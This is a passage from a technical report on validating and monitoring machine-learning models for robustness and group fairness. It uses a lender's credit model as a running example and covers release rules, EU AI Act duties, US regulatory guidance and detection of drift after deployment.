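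They then trained neural networks on faces and other images, with a penalty for differences between groups' losses. Stronger penalties narrowed the differences in error, but raised clean error and made more predictions flip under attack, by up to 9%. As a partial remedy, they capped the loss from any single example, so that a few badly misclassified examples could not move the decision boundary closer to the rest. This reduced errors under attack.

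The evidence concerns only fairness defined as equal error rates, and the theory treats the output class as the protected group. For neural networks, Tran and colleagues estimated each input's distance to the boundary from the gap between the model's two highest output probabilities, so a less confident model's inputs would seem closer to the boundary even if they were not. The argument also assumes the data stay the same, but better records for group B could reduce errors for that group without moving the boundary towards anyone.

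Chai and Wang (2023), in *To be Robust and to be Fair*, are more hopeful. They argue that training a model against ordinary attacks also helps against attacks designed to increase inequality, because both kinds lower the scores of people in the disadvantaged group who should receive a positive prediction and raise the scores of people in the advantaged group who should not. They also show that a model with a small gap between groups can still be vulnerable. On photographs of celebrities, an attack designed to increase inequality raised the difference in true positive rates between young and older people from 3 to 86 percentage points.

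For everyone else, the two attacks push in opposite directions. In this case, the proof assumes that the model changes smoothly and that each person resembles someone in the other group. It shows that robust training lowers an upper bound on how far predictions can move, but not that they will move less. The two papers are compatible because Chai and Wang ask whether the gap between groups stays stable under attack, while Tran and colleagues ask whether closing the gap makes more predictions fragile overall.

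### A parity limit on an income classifier

Rivas and Frank combined adversarial training with a limit on the demographic parity gap, the difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities. They used Adult Income, a set of 45,222 census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The models did not receive the person's sex, but the training program used it to enforce the limit. The square of the gap on attacked records must not exceed τ, so τ = 0.015 allows a gap of 12.2 percentage points. Training increases a penalty whenever the model exceeds this limit.

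These are the results for logistic regression, averaged over three runs, with an attack budget of 0.3. Gaps are men's rate minus women's, in percentage points:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | With parity limit, τ = 0.015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, clean | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy, attacked | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
| Demographic parity gap, clean | 19.0 | 18.5 | 9.1 |
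| Demographic parity gap, attacked | 23.9 | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| Equal opportunity gap, clean | 12.2 | 17.3 | −3.0 |
| Equal opportunity gap, attacked | 14.0 | 16.1 | −2.7 |

The attack widened the parity gap by 4.9 points on the ordinary model and by 0.7 on the adversarially trained one. This fits Chai and Wang's claim about stability. But adversarial training left the clean parity gap nearly unchanged and widened the clean equal opportunity gap. The true positive rate fell by about 4 points for men and 9 for women. The effect was much smaller in a small neural network, where the clean equal opportunity gap rose from 8.0 to 8.7.

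The parity limit roughly halved the parity gap, mostly by giving men fewer positive predictions. The share of men who received one fell from 24.9% to 16.5%, while the share of women rose from 6.4% to 7.3%. Among people who earned more than $50,000, the model now identified 42% of the men instead of 58%, and 45% of the women instead of 40%. The true positive rate had been 17.3 points higher for men, and was now about 3 points higher for women.

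Parity doesn't determine the sign of the equal opportunity gap, because two groups can receive the same share of positive predictions with different true and false positive rates. Suppose half of each group are actual positives. If one group has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, and the other has rates of 60% and 40%, both receive 50% positive predictions. Parity is exact, but the equal opportunity gap is 20 points, and swapping the two groups' rates reverses its sign.

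The reversal went against men here because the base rates differ. The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women earned more than $50,000. If a model had a true positive rate of 45% and a false positive rate of 4% for both sexes, it would mark 16.7% of men and 8.5% of women. That is a parity gap of about 8 points, even though the model treats men and women with the same outcome alike. To make the gap much smaller, the model would have to mark fewer high-earning men, or more women, including some who earn $50,000 or less. An organisation therefore has to decide which kind of equality it wants before it sets τ.

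With a tighter limit of τ = 0.005, the logistic model's parity gap under attack was only 0.25 points, but its equal opportunity gap was −19.9 points. Its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, lower than the 64.1% of the model with no defence.

The reversal at the tightest limit is clear, but three runs are too few to show where it begins. At τ = 0.015, the attacked logistic model still had a positive gap in one of the three runs. The study used one dataset and one kind of attack. Rivas and Frank also did not test a parity limit without adversarial training, so their results can't show whether the combination works better than the limit alone.

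### Retesting every group

After any remedy, the lender should rerun the clean, attack and shift tests for every group. Suppose it applies adversarial training to the model whose correct predictions for group B were so easy to overturn, and gets these accuracies:

| Test | Group A before | Group A after | Group B before | Group B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 94% | 95% | 89% |
| Attack | 90.3% | 92% | 66.5% | 84% |
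| Higher unemployment | 92% | 91% | 91% | 85% |

If 1% of group B's 500 monthly applications are attacks, the new model makes about one fewer error on those and about 30 more on the other 495. Someone who reran only the attack test would miss the extra errors and call the remedy a success, because the gap under attack shrinks from 24 points to 8.

The specification allows each group to lose at most 5 points of accuracy, and the lender should measure every loss from the original 95%. By that measure, the new model fails for group B, which loses 6 points on clean applications, 10 under higher unemployment and 11 under attack. The model appears to pass if the lender measures from its own clean accuracy, which is only 89% for group B. Accuracy under attack is 84%, exactly 5 points lower.

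The attack test needs new attacks, because applications altered to fool the old model may not fool the new one. The lender should also choose any new threshold before the final tests and run those tests on the complete system, including the clerks. The true and false positive rates that the specification requires would show whether a remedy reduces rejections of group B's reliable borrowers only by approving more of the group's defaulters.

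## Deciding whether to release the model

The lender needs a rule for deciding from the final test results whether to release the model. It should write the rule before it sees any results, because someone who already knows that the error rate is 10.4% can easily find reasons to set the limit at 11%.

The lender's specification allows accuracy to fall by at most 5 points from 95% in either group, so the model may get at most 10% of applications wrong under attack. That limit was provisional, and the lender can confirm it by looking at the process the model would replace. If clerks get 12% of the same altered applications wrong, any model that meets the 10% limit is an improvement. If they get only 6% wrong, the lender should lower the limit or write down why it would accept a worse result.

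### Judging the upper bound

Suppose the final attack test gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications tested | 10,000 | 500 | 10,500 |
| Wrong under attack | 800 | 40 | 840 |
| Observed error | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 95% interval for the true error | 7.5% to 8.5% | 5.9% to 10.7% | 7.5% to 8.5% |
| Result against the 10% limit | Pass | Unproven | Not used |

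With an observed error p in n cases, the upper end of the interval is

upper bound = [p + z²/2n + z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A group passes if its upper bound is below the limit and fails if its lower bound is above it. Otherwise the case is unproven. For measures where higher is better, such as the true positive rate, the lower bound has to clear the limit.

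The lender judges the model by the bound because it has to show that the error rate is low enough, and an observed rate of 8% in a sample as small as this one (40 errors in 500 applications) does not show that. A model with a true error rate of 10% would make 40 or fewer errors in a sample of this size about 8% of the time.

With 500 applications from group B, the model passes for that group only if it makes at most 36 errors, an observed rate of 7.2%. It could pass for group A with an observed rate of 9.4%. The limit on the true error is the same for both groups, but one could object that the test holds the model to a stricter standard for the smaller group, and that group B also loses if the lender shelves a model that works for it. This objection is a good reason to collect more data on group B before the test.

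The combined result passes easily despite the doubt about group B, so the lender should require a pass in each group. This needs no correction for multiple comparisons, since a model that breaks the limit in any group still has to pass that group's test. But good models will fail more often. A model that meets the limit in all eight groups and has an 80% chance of passing each test will pass all eight only 17% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

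The interval accounts for chance variation in which applications the lender tested, but not for the possibility that the attack was weak. If a stronger attack raised group A's error by 2 points, the upper bound would be 10.6% and the case would be unproven.

### What to do about an unproven group

The lender can collect more data. If the measured error stayed at 8%, 1,000 applications from group B would bring the upper bound down to 9.8%, which passes. But even if the true error is 8%, the model would pass only about 57% of the time with a sample of 1,000. An 80% chance of passing requires about 1,660 applications, more than three months' worth. Old loans are quicker to use than new ones, because the lender needs a year to learn whether a new borrower has repaid.

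The team should also fix the sample size in advance. If it tested after each of five equal batches and stopped at the first pass, a model with a true error rate of exactly 10% would pass about 7% of the time instead of 2.5%.

The lender could also restrict the model's use. Sending every application from group B to a clerk could count as unlawful differential treatment, so the restriction should be based on risk rather than group. For example, the model could decide only applications for which the lender takes income from payroll records, since a fraudster can change fewer fields in them. The lender would then have to repeat the test on those applications and count how many people in each group the restriction excludes.

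Delaying release avoids the new model's errors but continues those of the old process. If clerks get 8% of ordinary applications wrong and the model gets 5% wrong, each month of delay means about 15 extra wrong decisions in group B.

The lender can also accept the uncertainty and give its reasons. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued with two other US bank regulators, says that an urgent business need may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete. The bank should then explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and decide on controls, such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. A written acceptance should also state who made the decision, what evidence is missing and when the permission ends. The combined pass rate is not a good reason, because it contains almost no information about group B.

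None of this applies to a group that has clearly failed. More data would only confirm the failure, so the lender has to repair the model or give it up.

### Releasing in stages

Shadow deployment means running a model on live inputs without letting its outputs affect anyone. The lender would score each month's 10,000 applications with the new model while the old process kept making the decisions. This would show whether fields arrive in the expected form, how many applications get no usable score, and whether approval rates differ from those in the tests. If the model and the old process gave different results on 600 applications, staff could read them all.

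A short shadow period can miss rare faults in a small group. A fault that affects one in 1,000 of group B's applications has only a 39% chance of appearing among the group's 500 applications in a month. The lender also can't learn whether the model was right to approve people whom the old process refused, because those people never received a loan. Nor can it see how fraudsters would adapt to the model, because they never see the model's decisions.

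The lender could run a limited trial in which the model makes the real decisions on a random tenth of applications. Random selection keeps the comparison with the old process fair, whereas a single branch might have richer applicants. The trial would show how clerks treat the model's referrals, which applicants appeal, and how fraudsters first respond. Only about 50 of the trial's 1,000 monthly applications would come from group B. Even if the model got all 50 right, its true error rate for that group could be as high as 6%, so the trial can catch a severe failure but cannot replace the earlier test.

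The lender also needs to be able to return to its old process. It should keep enough clerks to run that process, practise the switch, and write down which results would trigger it. After switching back, the lender can reconsider a refusal but may never recover the money from a fraudulent loan, so the trial should be small enough that the lender can afford the worst case. If 1% of the 1,000 applications were attacks and each received the maximum loan of $20,000, the lender would lose $200,000 in a month.

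The lender should also widen the model's use in steps, because attackers have more to gain from a model that decides more loans. Approval for each step covers only the version, threshold and purpose that the lender tested. Changing the threshold, as British police did for their face searches, is a new release decision and requires new test results for every group.

### The validation file

An outsider should be able to repeat the tests from the validation file without asking the people who ran them. For the lender, it would contain:

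- the specification and limits, with the date and the name of whoever approved them
- the exact model, the code that prepares its inputs, the decision threshold and the clerks' instructions
- the test data, or a secure way to reach them, with the dates they cover, the rule for labelling repayment and every exclusion
- the attack code, with its budget, step size, number of steps, restarts and random seeds, and the share of altered applications that were valid
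- the original and altered version of each application, with the model's output for both
- counts for each group, including cases with no score and proofs that ran out of time
- earlier versions of the model and failed or abandoned tests
- known weaknesses, accepted exceptions and the reasons for them

If the file includes the altered applications, an outsider can check a successful attack by running the model once on each. Checking that the other applications are safe is harder, because the outsider has to repeat the search for attacks and should also try a different search method. Failed tests belong in the file too, because a pass is weaker evidence if the lender tried ten versions of the model on the same data and reported only the best.

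The file also contains working attacks and people's financial records, so the lender should restrict and log access to it. The testers can check that the file is complete by seeing whether a colleague who took no part in the tests can reproduce the counts from it.

### Who should run the tests

The developer knows the model best and can run white-box attacks. But the developer also benefits if the model passes, and the results of Tramèr and colleagues are a reason not to rely on a developer's own attacks alone.

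The deployer, the organisation that uses the model, has the cases the model will handle and the staff who will use it, so it may find problems that the developer's tests missed, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's first sepsis model. But many deployers buy their models and cannot see inside them. The Federal Reserve warns banks that a vendor may withhold code, data or methods, but still expects someone inside or outside the bank to validate the product. A bank can run attacks that need only the model's outputs. It should also write into the contract a right to test the model, enough queries to do so, and notice of every change.

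An independent body has less reason to want the model to pass, provided its next contract does not depend on a pass. But whoever commissions the test may control when the results are published, as the Home Office did with the National Physical Laboratory's report on face recognition. An independent test therefore needs an agreement, before it starts, on access to the model and on who may publish the results.

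A good test needs more than independence. The Federal Reserve uses the term "effective challenge" for criticism by people with enough expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made. It judges validation by the rigour of the review, not by the reviewers' place in the organisation. In the lender's case, it would be sensible for the developer to run the first attacks, the lender to test the whole system on its own applicants, and an outsider to design the adaptive attack and repeat a sample of the other tests.

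### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how robust. Under *Article 15*, as published online by the European Commission, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists creditworthiness assessment among the high-risk uses, so a European lender would need evidence on all these points.

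Article 15 covers the two kinds of failure in this report separately. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers attacks as a cybersecurity issue. It names adversarial examples and data poisoning, but requires measures against them only "where appropriate". A validation file should state which paragraph each test addresses, because neither kind of test can replace the other.

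*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. One difficulty is that the Act's wording gives no rule for weighing resilience against accuracy. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean data, so a developer cannot always maximize both and has to choose between them and justify the choice.

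Article 15 requires developers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires the instructions to cover robustness too. Neither article sets a perturbation budget, a confidence level or a maximum gap between groups.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* reports that it left the Act's core requirements unchanged. According to Legal 500, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. A lender that releases a model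 in early 2027 would therefore have to decide whether each later redesign brings the model under these duties.

The Omnibus also makes it easier to test each group. The Act already let developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. According to its recitals, the Omnibus extends this permission to organisations that deploy such systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI, where the processing is strictly necessary. A lender that bought its model could therefore have a legal basis for collecting the group labels it needs.

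### Technical standards under the Act

Technical standards are supposed to make "appropriate level" more precise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity among the subjects on which the Commission requested standards from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. A developer that follows a harmonised standard can be presumed to meet the part of the Act that the standard covers.

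By early December 2026 the only such standard was EN 18286, which covers quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that following it gives a presumption of compliance with Article 17, on quality management. A developer that follows it fully would therefore still have to work out what Article 15 requires of its model.

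The robustness standard is much further behind. In May 2025 DIN, the German standards body, listed a joint project on accuracy and robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* now has separate parts on robustness and accuracy, both with a start date of 4 August 2026. The cybersecurity standard, which would be relevant to adversarial inputs, is further along. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft went out for comment in May 2026 and publication is planned for January 2027.

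The first versions of the standards probably won't settle every dispute. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets a draft skip the final vote if national members support it at the comment stage, with their comments held over for the next version. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The request matters for validators because the people who write the robustness standard will influence how much failure counts as acceptable.

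The Act's duties were postponed partly because the standards were delayed, but Legal 500 points out that the new dates do not depend on when the standards appear. A lender should plan for December 2027 using its own limits and replace them if a standard requires more.

### Planned changes to medical devices in the United States

A medical device maker often needs to update its model after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets the maker ask for permission in advance by submitting a plan. The FDA recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes it covers without a new application for each one.

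Robustness evidence belongs in the validation method and the impact assessment. For example, a maker that expects to retrain a model for a new scanner could promise to release the update only if the lower bound on its sensitivity is at least 85% for both men and women. If the new version finds the disease in 180 of 200 affected women, its sensitivity is 90% and the lower bound is 85.1%, which just meets the threshold for women. The FDA sets no general threshold, so the maker proposes one and the agency decides whether to accept it.

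Even with the plan, some changes still require a new submission, and the guidance covers when they do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA states that its guidance documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities, as quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. A maker can therefore propose a different method, but the FDA still reviews the device before it goes on sale.

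### Bank models in the United States

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and other bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models. The OCC issued the new guidance to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not following it. Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

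The guidance calls for evidence of how a model performs under ordinary changes in data. Its example tests include running the model on cases and periods outside its training data and comparing different assumptions. It also recommends monitoring for changes in clients and market conditions. If errors persistently exceed performance thresholds chosen by the bank, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

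It does not mention adversarial inputs or separate results for groups of people. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. When a model wrongly refuses a reliable borrower in group B, the bank may lose only a little interest, so this definition gives the bank little reason to look for such errors, though discrimination law gives it a stronger one.

If the lender were a large American bank, the guidance would apply to its loan model but not to the assistant that reads applicants' documents and sends emails. The regulators left out generative AI and agents because these technologies are new and changing quickly. They expect each bank to decide, through its risk management, what controls such systems need.

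## Monitoring and retesting after release

The lender tested its model on past applications. After release, its applicants, suppliers and attackers can all change, so it has to keep checking whether the model still meets its specification. It can watch five kinds of signal, listed here in the order in which they arrive:

| Signal | When the lender has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input quality | Within minutes | Blank fields, impossible values, credit records that arrive late |
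| Input distributions | Days to weeks | Share of applicants who earn less than $30,000 |
| Scores and decisions | Days to weeks | Approval rate in each group |
| Overrides and complaints | Weeks | Share of refusals that clerks reverse |
| Confirmed outcomes | About a year | Loans with three missed payments in the first twelve months |

Only the last row measures error directly, and the lender can't wait for it. Complaints arrive sooner but come from an unrepresentative group. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops whose participants expected most users to ignore automated requests for feedback unless they were unhappy.

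Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, offers some evidence that early signals are useful. The study followed four models in a large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds in that time, yet all four got worse:

| Model | AUC before release | AUC, first 6 months | AUC, later | Calibration slope before release | Slope, first 6 months | Slope, later |
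|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital patients | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcomes after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme. The deterioration model also came to overestimate risk, so that a prediction of 50% corresponded to a true risk of about 41%. For the deterioration and sepsis models, calibration worsened while the AUC had barely changed. The scan model's AUC, by contrast, fell by 0.03 in the first six months, when the change in its slope was still small enough to be due to chance.

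In all four models, calibration was worse when more inputs were missing, and in three it was also worse when data arrived late. Changes in patient demographics had little relation to calibration. The rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts, which was recorded for only two models, also had little relation to it. Missing inputs were visible immediately, whereas outcomes took between one day and eight weeks to arrive. But Kopanitsa looked for associations in past records and did not run an alarm with a fixed limit, so the study cannot show how many false alarms such a system would raise. It also covers only one organisation.

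### Testing whether the inputs have changed

A two-sample test checks whether old and new data could plausibly come from the same source. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared several, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which examines one numerical field at a time. For every value z, it takes the share of old cases at or below z and the share of new cases at or below z, and finds the largest difference:

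Z = max over z of | F_old(z) − F_new(z) |

If 40% of last year's applicants earned less than $30,000 and 44% of this month's applicants do, Z is at least 4 percentage points. The test assumes that cases are independent, and repeated applications from one person would violate that assumption.

With n old and m new cases, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level when Z exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/nm). Testing each of the lender's thirty fields at 5% would produce too many false alarms, so the lender applies the Bonferroni correction, which raises 1.36 to 1.88. If it compared a month's applications with the same number of old ones, it would detect a gap of 2.7 points in group A, but the gap in group B would have to reach 12 points.

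The lender can also test the model's scores, which takes one test instead of thirty. Rabanser and colleagues got their best results by testing a classifier's outputs, although they worked with images and mostly simulated the shifts. Such a test would easily detect the credit bureau's new definition of a missed payment, which lowered every score by 0.8. Estimated from the scores of reliable borrowers, Z would be about 16 points in group A and 31 in group B.

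False alarms are common because many changes do no harm. If an advertisement attracts more applicants with high incomes, and the model is just as accurate for them, the test still raises an alarm. Even if nothing changes, a weekly test at the 5% level gives two or three false alarms a year. To find out whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones, getting true labels for the cases it most confidently classifies as new, and checking the original model on those. This shows whether the model does badly on the most unusual cases, but it doesn't estimate average accuracy.

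The test cannot detect a change in the relation between input and outcome. Suppose the new law on pausing student loans makes debts less predictive of repayment and raises the model's error from 5% to 8%, but applicants fill in the form as before. The fields and scores would stay the same, so the test would not raise an alarm however much data it had.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, try to estimate accuracy itself. Their method, average thresholded confidence, uses the probability that a model assigns to its own prediction:

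1. Measure the model's error on labelled test cases. Suppose it gets 500 of 10,000 applications wrong, or 5%.
2. Find the confidence level that 5% of those cases fall below, say 0.62. These don't have to be the same cases the model got wrong.
3. Count the share of new cases below 0.62. If it is 8%, the estimated error is 8%.

On image and language benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same confidence level continues to match the error rate. If that assumption fails, the estimate can be too high or too low. If a new form leaves more fields blank, the model may become less confident but still make the right decisions, which produces a false alarm. After the change in student loans, the model's confidence would stay the same, so the estimate would remain at 5% while the true error was 8%.

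Garg and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem without assumptions about how the data have changed. A tiny example shows why. Suppose a model approves everyone with a permanent job and refuses everyone else. Last year half of the applicants had permanent jobs. Of those, 90% repaid, compared with 30% of the others. This month only a quarter have permanent jobs, which could have come about in two ways:

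| | Last year | This month, if people with the same kind of job repay as before | This month, if repayers and defaulters have the same mix of jobs as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent jobs | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Will repay | 60% | 45% | 20% |
| Model's error | 20% | 25% | 15% |

This month's applications are identical in both cases, so the lender can't tell from them whether the error has risen or fallen. It needs other evidence, such as a report that many local people have lost their jobs.

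*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tries to reduce false alarms by tracking disagreement between models instead of shifts in the data. If models that used to agree start to give different answers to the same applications, some of them must be wrong. The method is proven to detect harmful shifts, but only under certain assumptions about the change. Models that all learned the old relation between debt and repayment could still agree after that relation stopped holding.

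### How long it takes to notice more errors

Suppose the lender knows that the model's normal error is 5% and wants an 80% chance of noticing a rise to 8%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. It needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92))² / 0.03² ≈ 477

cases with known outcomes. This is fewer than the 1,055 per group needed to compare two groups, because the lender already knows one of the rates. Group A supplies 477 applications in about a day and a half, and group B takes about 29 days.

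Monitoring only the overall error would reveal the problem far more slowly. If the error rises to 8% in group B and stays at 5% in group A, the overall rate rises to just 5.15%. Detecting this increase takes about 167,000 applications, or almost 17 months.

The lender shouldn't repeat the calculation every day until it gives an alarm, because each repeat adds another chance of a false alarm. Some of the clinical monitoring systems described in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) use a running total called a CUSUM chart. To detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, the total could go up by 0.936 for each wrong decision and down by 0.064 for each right one, without ever dropping below zero. It tends to fall when the error rate is 5% and rise when it is 8%. The lender chooses the total that triggers an alarm, and a lower threshold gives earlier warnings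 but more false alarms.

### Late and missing outcomes

These times hold only if the lender learns immediately whether each decision was right, but its rule for labelling defaults requires a twelve-month wait. If the error rate rose to 8% on the day of release, the model would make about 3,400 extra wrong decisions in group A before the first complete outcomes arrived, and about 200 in group B before enough outcomes had arrived to raise an alarm. The lender could instead count payments missed in the first three months, provided it has checked on older loans that these predict later defaults.

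A more serious problem is that only people who received loans can repay or default. The bureau's change made the model refuse reliable borrowers much more often, especially in group B. The loans it still granted would have been safer than before, so the default rate would have fallen and the model would have seemed to improve.

The lender could approve a small random share of the applicants whom the model refuses and see how many repay. If the model refuses 30% of applications and the lender approves 5% of those refusals at random, the lender would grant 150 such loans a month, but only seven or eight would go to people in group B. After a year it would have about 90 loans for that group, enough to estimate the group's repayment rate only to within about 10 percentage points. The lender could limit its losses by keeping these loans small.

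*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a similar check for hospitals where software reports on X-rays without a radiologist. Radiologists would read a random sample of the images the software marked as normal. Waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, since hospitals report few problems with medical devices.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) examines what happens when doctors treat patients because a model has warned about them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without treatment, and the doctors prevent 30 of those cases. The records then show 10 correct warnings and 90 false alarms, so the model looks less accurate because doctors prevented illnesses it had correctly predicted.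 In the study of Epic's second sepsis model, the possible bias would instead have made the model look better.

A few true labels can correct an estimate made without them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines the two kinds of data. In its simplest form, this type of estimate is

error = average guessed error over all cases + average of (true error − guessed error) over the labelled cases

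Suppose a method estimates an error rate of 5% for 10,000 cases. If it also estimates 5% for a labelled sample of 300 of them, but the true rate in that sample is 8%, the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 8%. The sample must be random. If it contained only granted loans, it would again leave out refused applicants. The correction is also noisy. If the method's estimates don't correlate with the errors on individual cases, the corrected estimate is no better than one from the 300 labelled cases alone, which is uncertain by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

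### Signs of an attack

A fraudster who sees only "approved" or "refused" has to work by trial and error. The lender may therefore receive nearly identical applications under different names, perhaps from the same device, with small changes to the income, amount or purpose. The fraudster stops changing an application once the model approves it, so successful fraudulent applications tend to score just above the approval threshold.

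Suppose about 200 applications a month normally score just above the threshold and about 200 just below. A month with 260 above and 140 below would be very unlikely by chance. But honest people can also produce this pattern. Someone who is refused may reapply for a smaller loan, and a broker who has learned what the lender accepts may send many similar applications from one computer.

If attacks are rare, most alarms will concern honest applicants. If 1% of the 10,000 monthly applications are attacks, and a detector flags 80% of attacks and 2% of honest applications, it flags 80 attacks and 198 honest applications. The lender should respond to a flag with a further check, such as a request for payslips, rather than a refusal. It should also compare false alarm rates between groups of applicants, because one group may use brokers more often.

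### When to test again

Some events call for new tests even if every monitoring signal looks normal:

| Change | Example | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The lender retrains the model on recent loans | All of them, with newly computed attacks |
| Threshold | The lender approves lower scores to gain customers | True and false positive rates in each group, and the attack tests |
| Population | The lender opens in another region | Accuracy on local loans, by group |
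| Sensor | Applicants start to photograph their payslips | Blurred and badly lit images, by group |
| Supplier | The lender changes credit bureaus | Both bureaus' records for the same applicants |
| Published attack | Researchers break a similar model | The new attack, adapted to the lender's application rules |

A new threshold can change who suffers from errors, as it did in the police face searches. A published attack needs urgent attention. Vassilev, quoted by NIST, says that hackers who find a vulnerability in one company's system usually exploit the same weakness elsewhere soon after.

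Suppliers don't always announce changes. If the lender buys its model, it can check for changes by submitting the same 200 invented applications every day and comparing the scores. A loan model should give identical scores each time, so any difference means someone has changed the model or the software around it. The assistant's replies vary even when nothing has changed, so the lender would have to compare the assistant's failure rates over many runs.

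### Responding to a failure

Participants in workshops described by Rao and colleagues said it was often unclear what to do when monitoring found something unusual. The lender should decide beforehand who can stop the model, including at weekends, and which results they must stop it for. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing a system, depending on the risk.

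Suppose the lender discovers the bureau's new definition a month after it took effect. It should first contain the harm, for example by suspending automatic refusals and sending those cases to clerks. Rolling back to an earlier version of the model works when the model itself caused the fault, but here the earlier version would receive the same altered records. The lender instead has to convert the bureau's data to the old definition or adjust the threshold. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a way to estimate, without recent outcomes, how much performance each repair would recover.

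The lender then has to find the people affected. If 80% of applicants in each group are reliable, the change led the model to refuse about 430 more reliable applicants in group A that month and 60 more in group B. The lender doesn't know which refused applicants are reliable, but it can add 0.8 to the score of every refused application and see which ones cross the threshold. It can do this only if it kept the inputs as they arrived, the scores, the model version and the threshold.

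The lender should tell affected applicants what happened and offer them a new decision. It shouldn't rely on complaints to find them, because applicants rarely know why a model refused them. A new offer may come too late for someone who has already taken a more expensive loan elsewhere, so the lender may also need to consider compensation.

Finally, the lender should add the case to its tests, along with variations such as a bureau that counts payments as missed after 10 or 20 days. It should keep these cases out of the training data, since the next model may otherwise pass by memorising them.

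### Duties after release

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires providers to base this monitoring on a written plan and include the plan in the system's technical documentation. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template. That is three months before the high-risk duties begin to apply to credit assessment, so a lender that waits for the template will have little time to collect baseline data.

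Providers must also report serious incidents. They report to the EU's AI Office for certain systems, including those where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. Systems that financial institutions provide under existing financial supervision are exempt from this arrangement, so the lender would normally deal with a national authority.

The starting date for some products needs checking. According to Digital Policy Alert, the monitoring and reporting duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to high-risk AI covered by a list of EU product laws. The Act's robustness requirements for AI in products start two years later. A manufacturer could therefore have to report failures before it has to meet those requirements.

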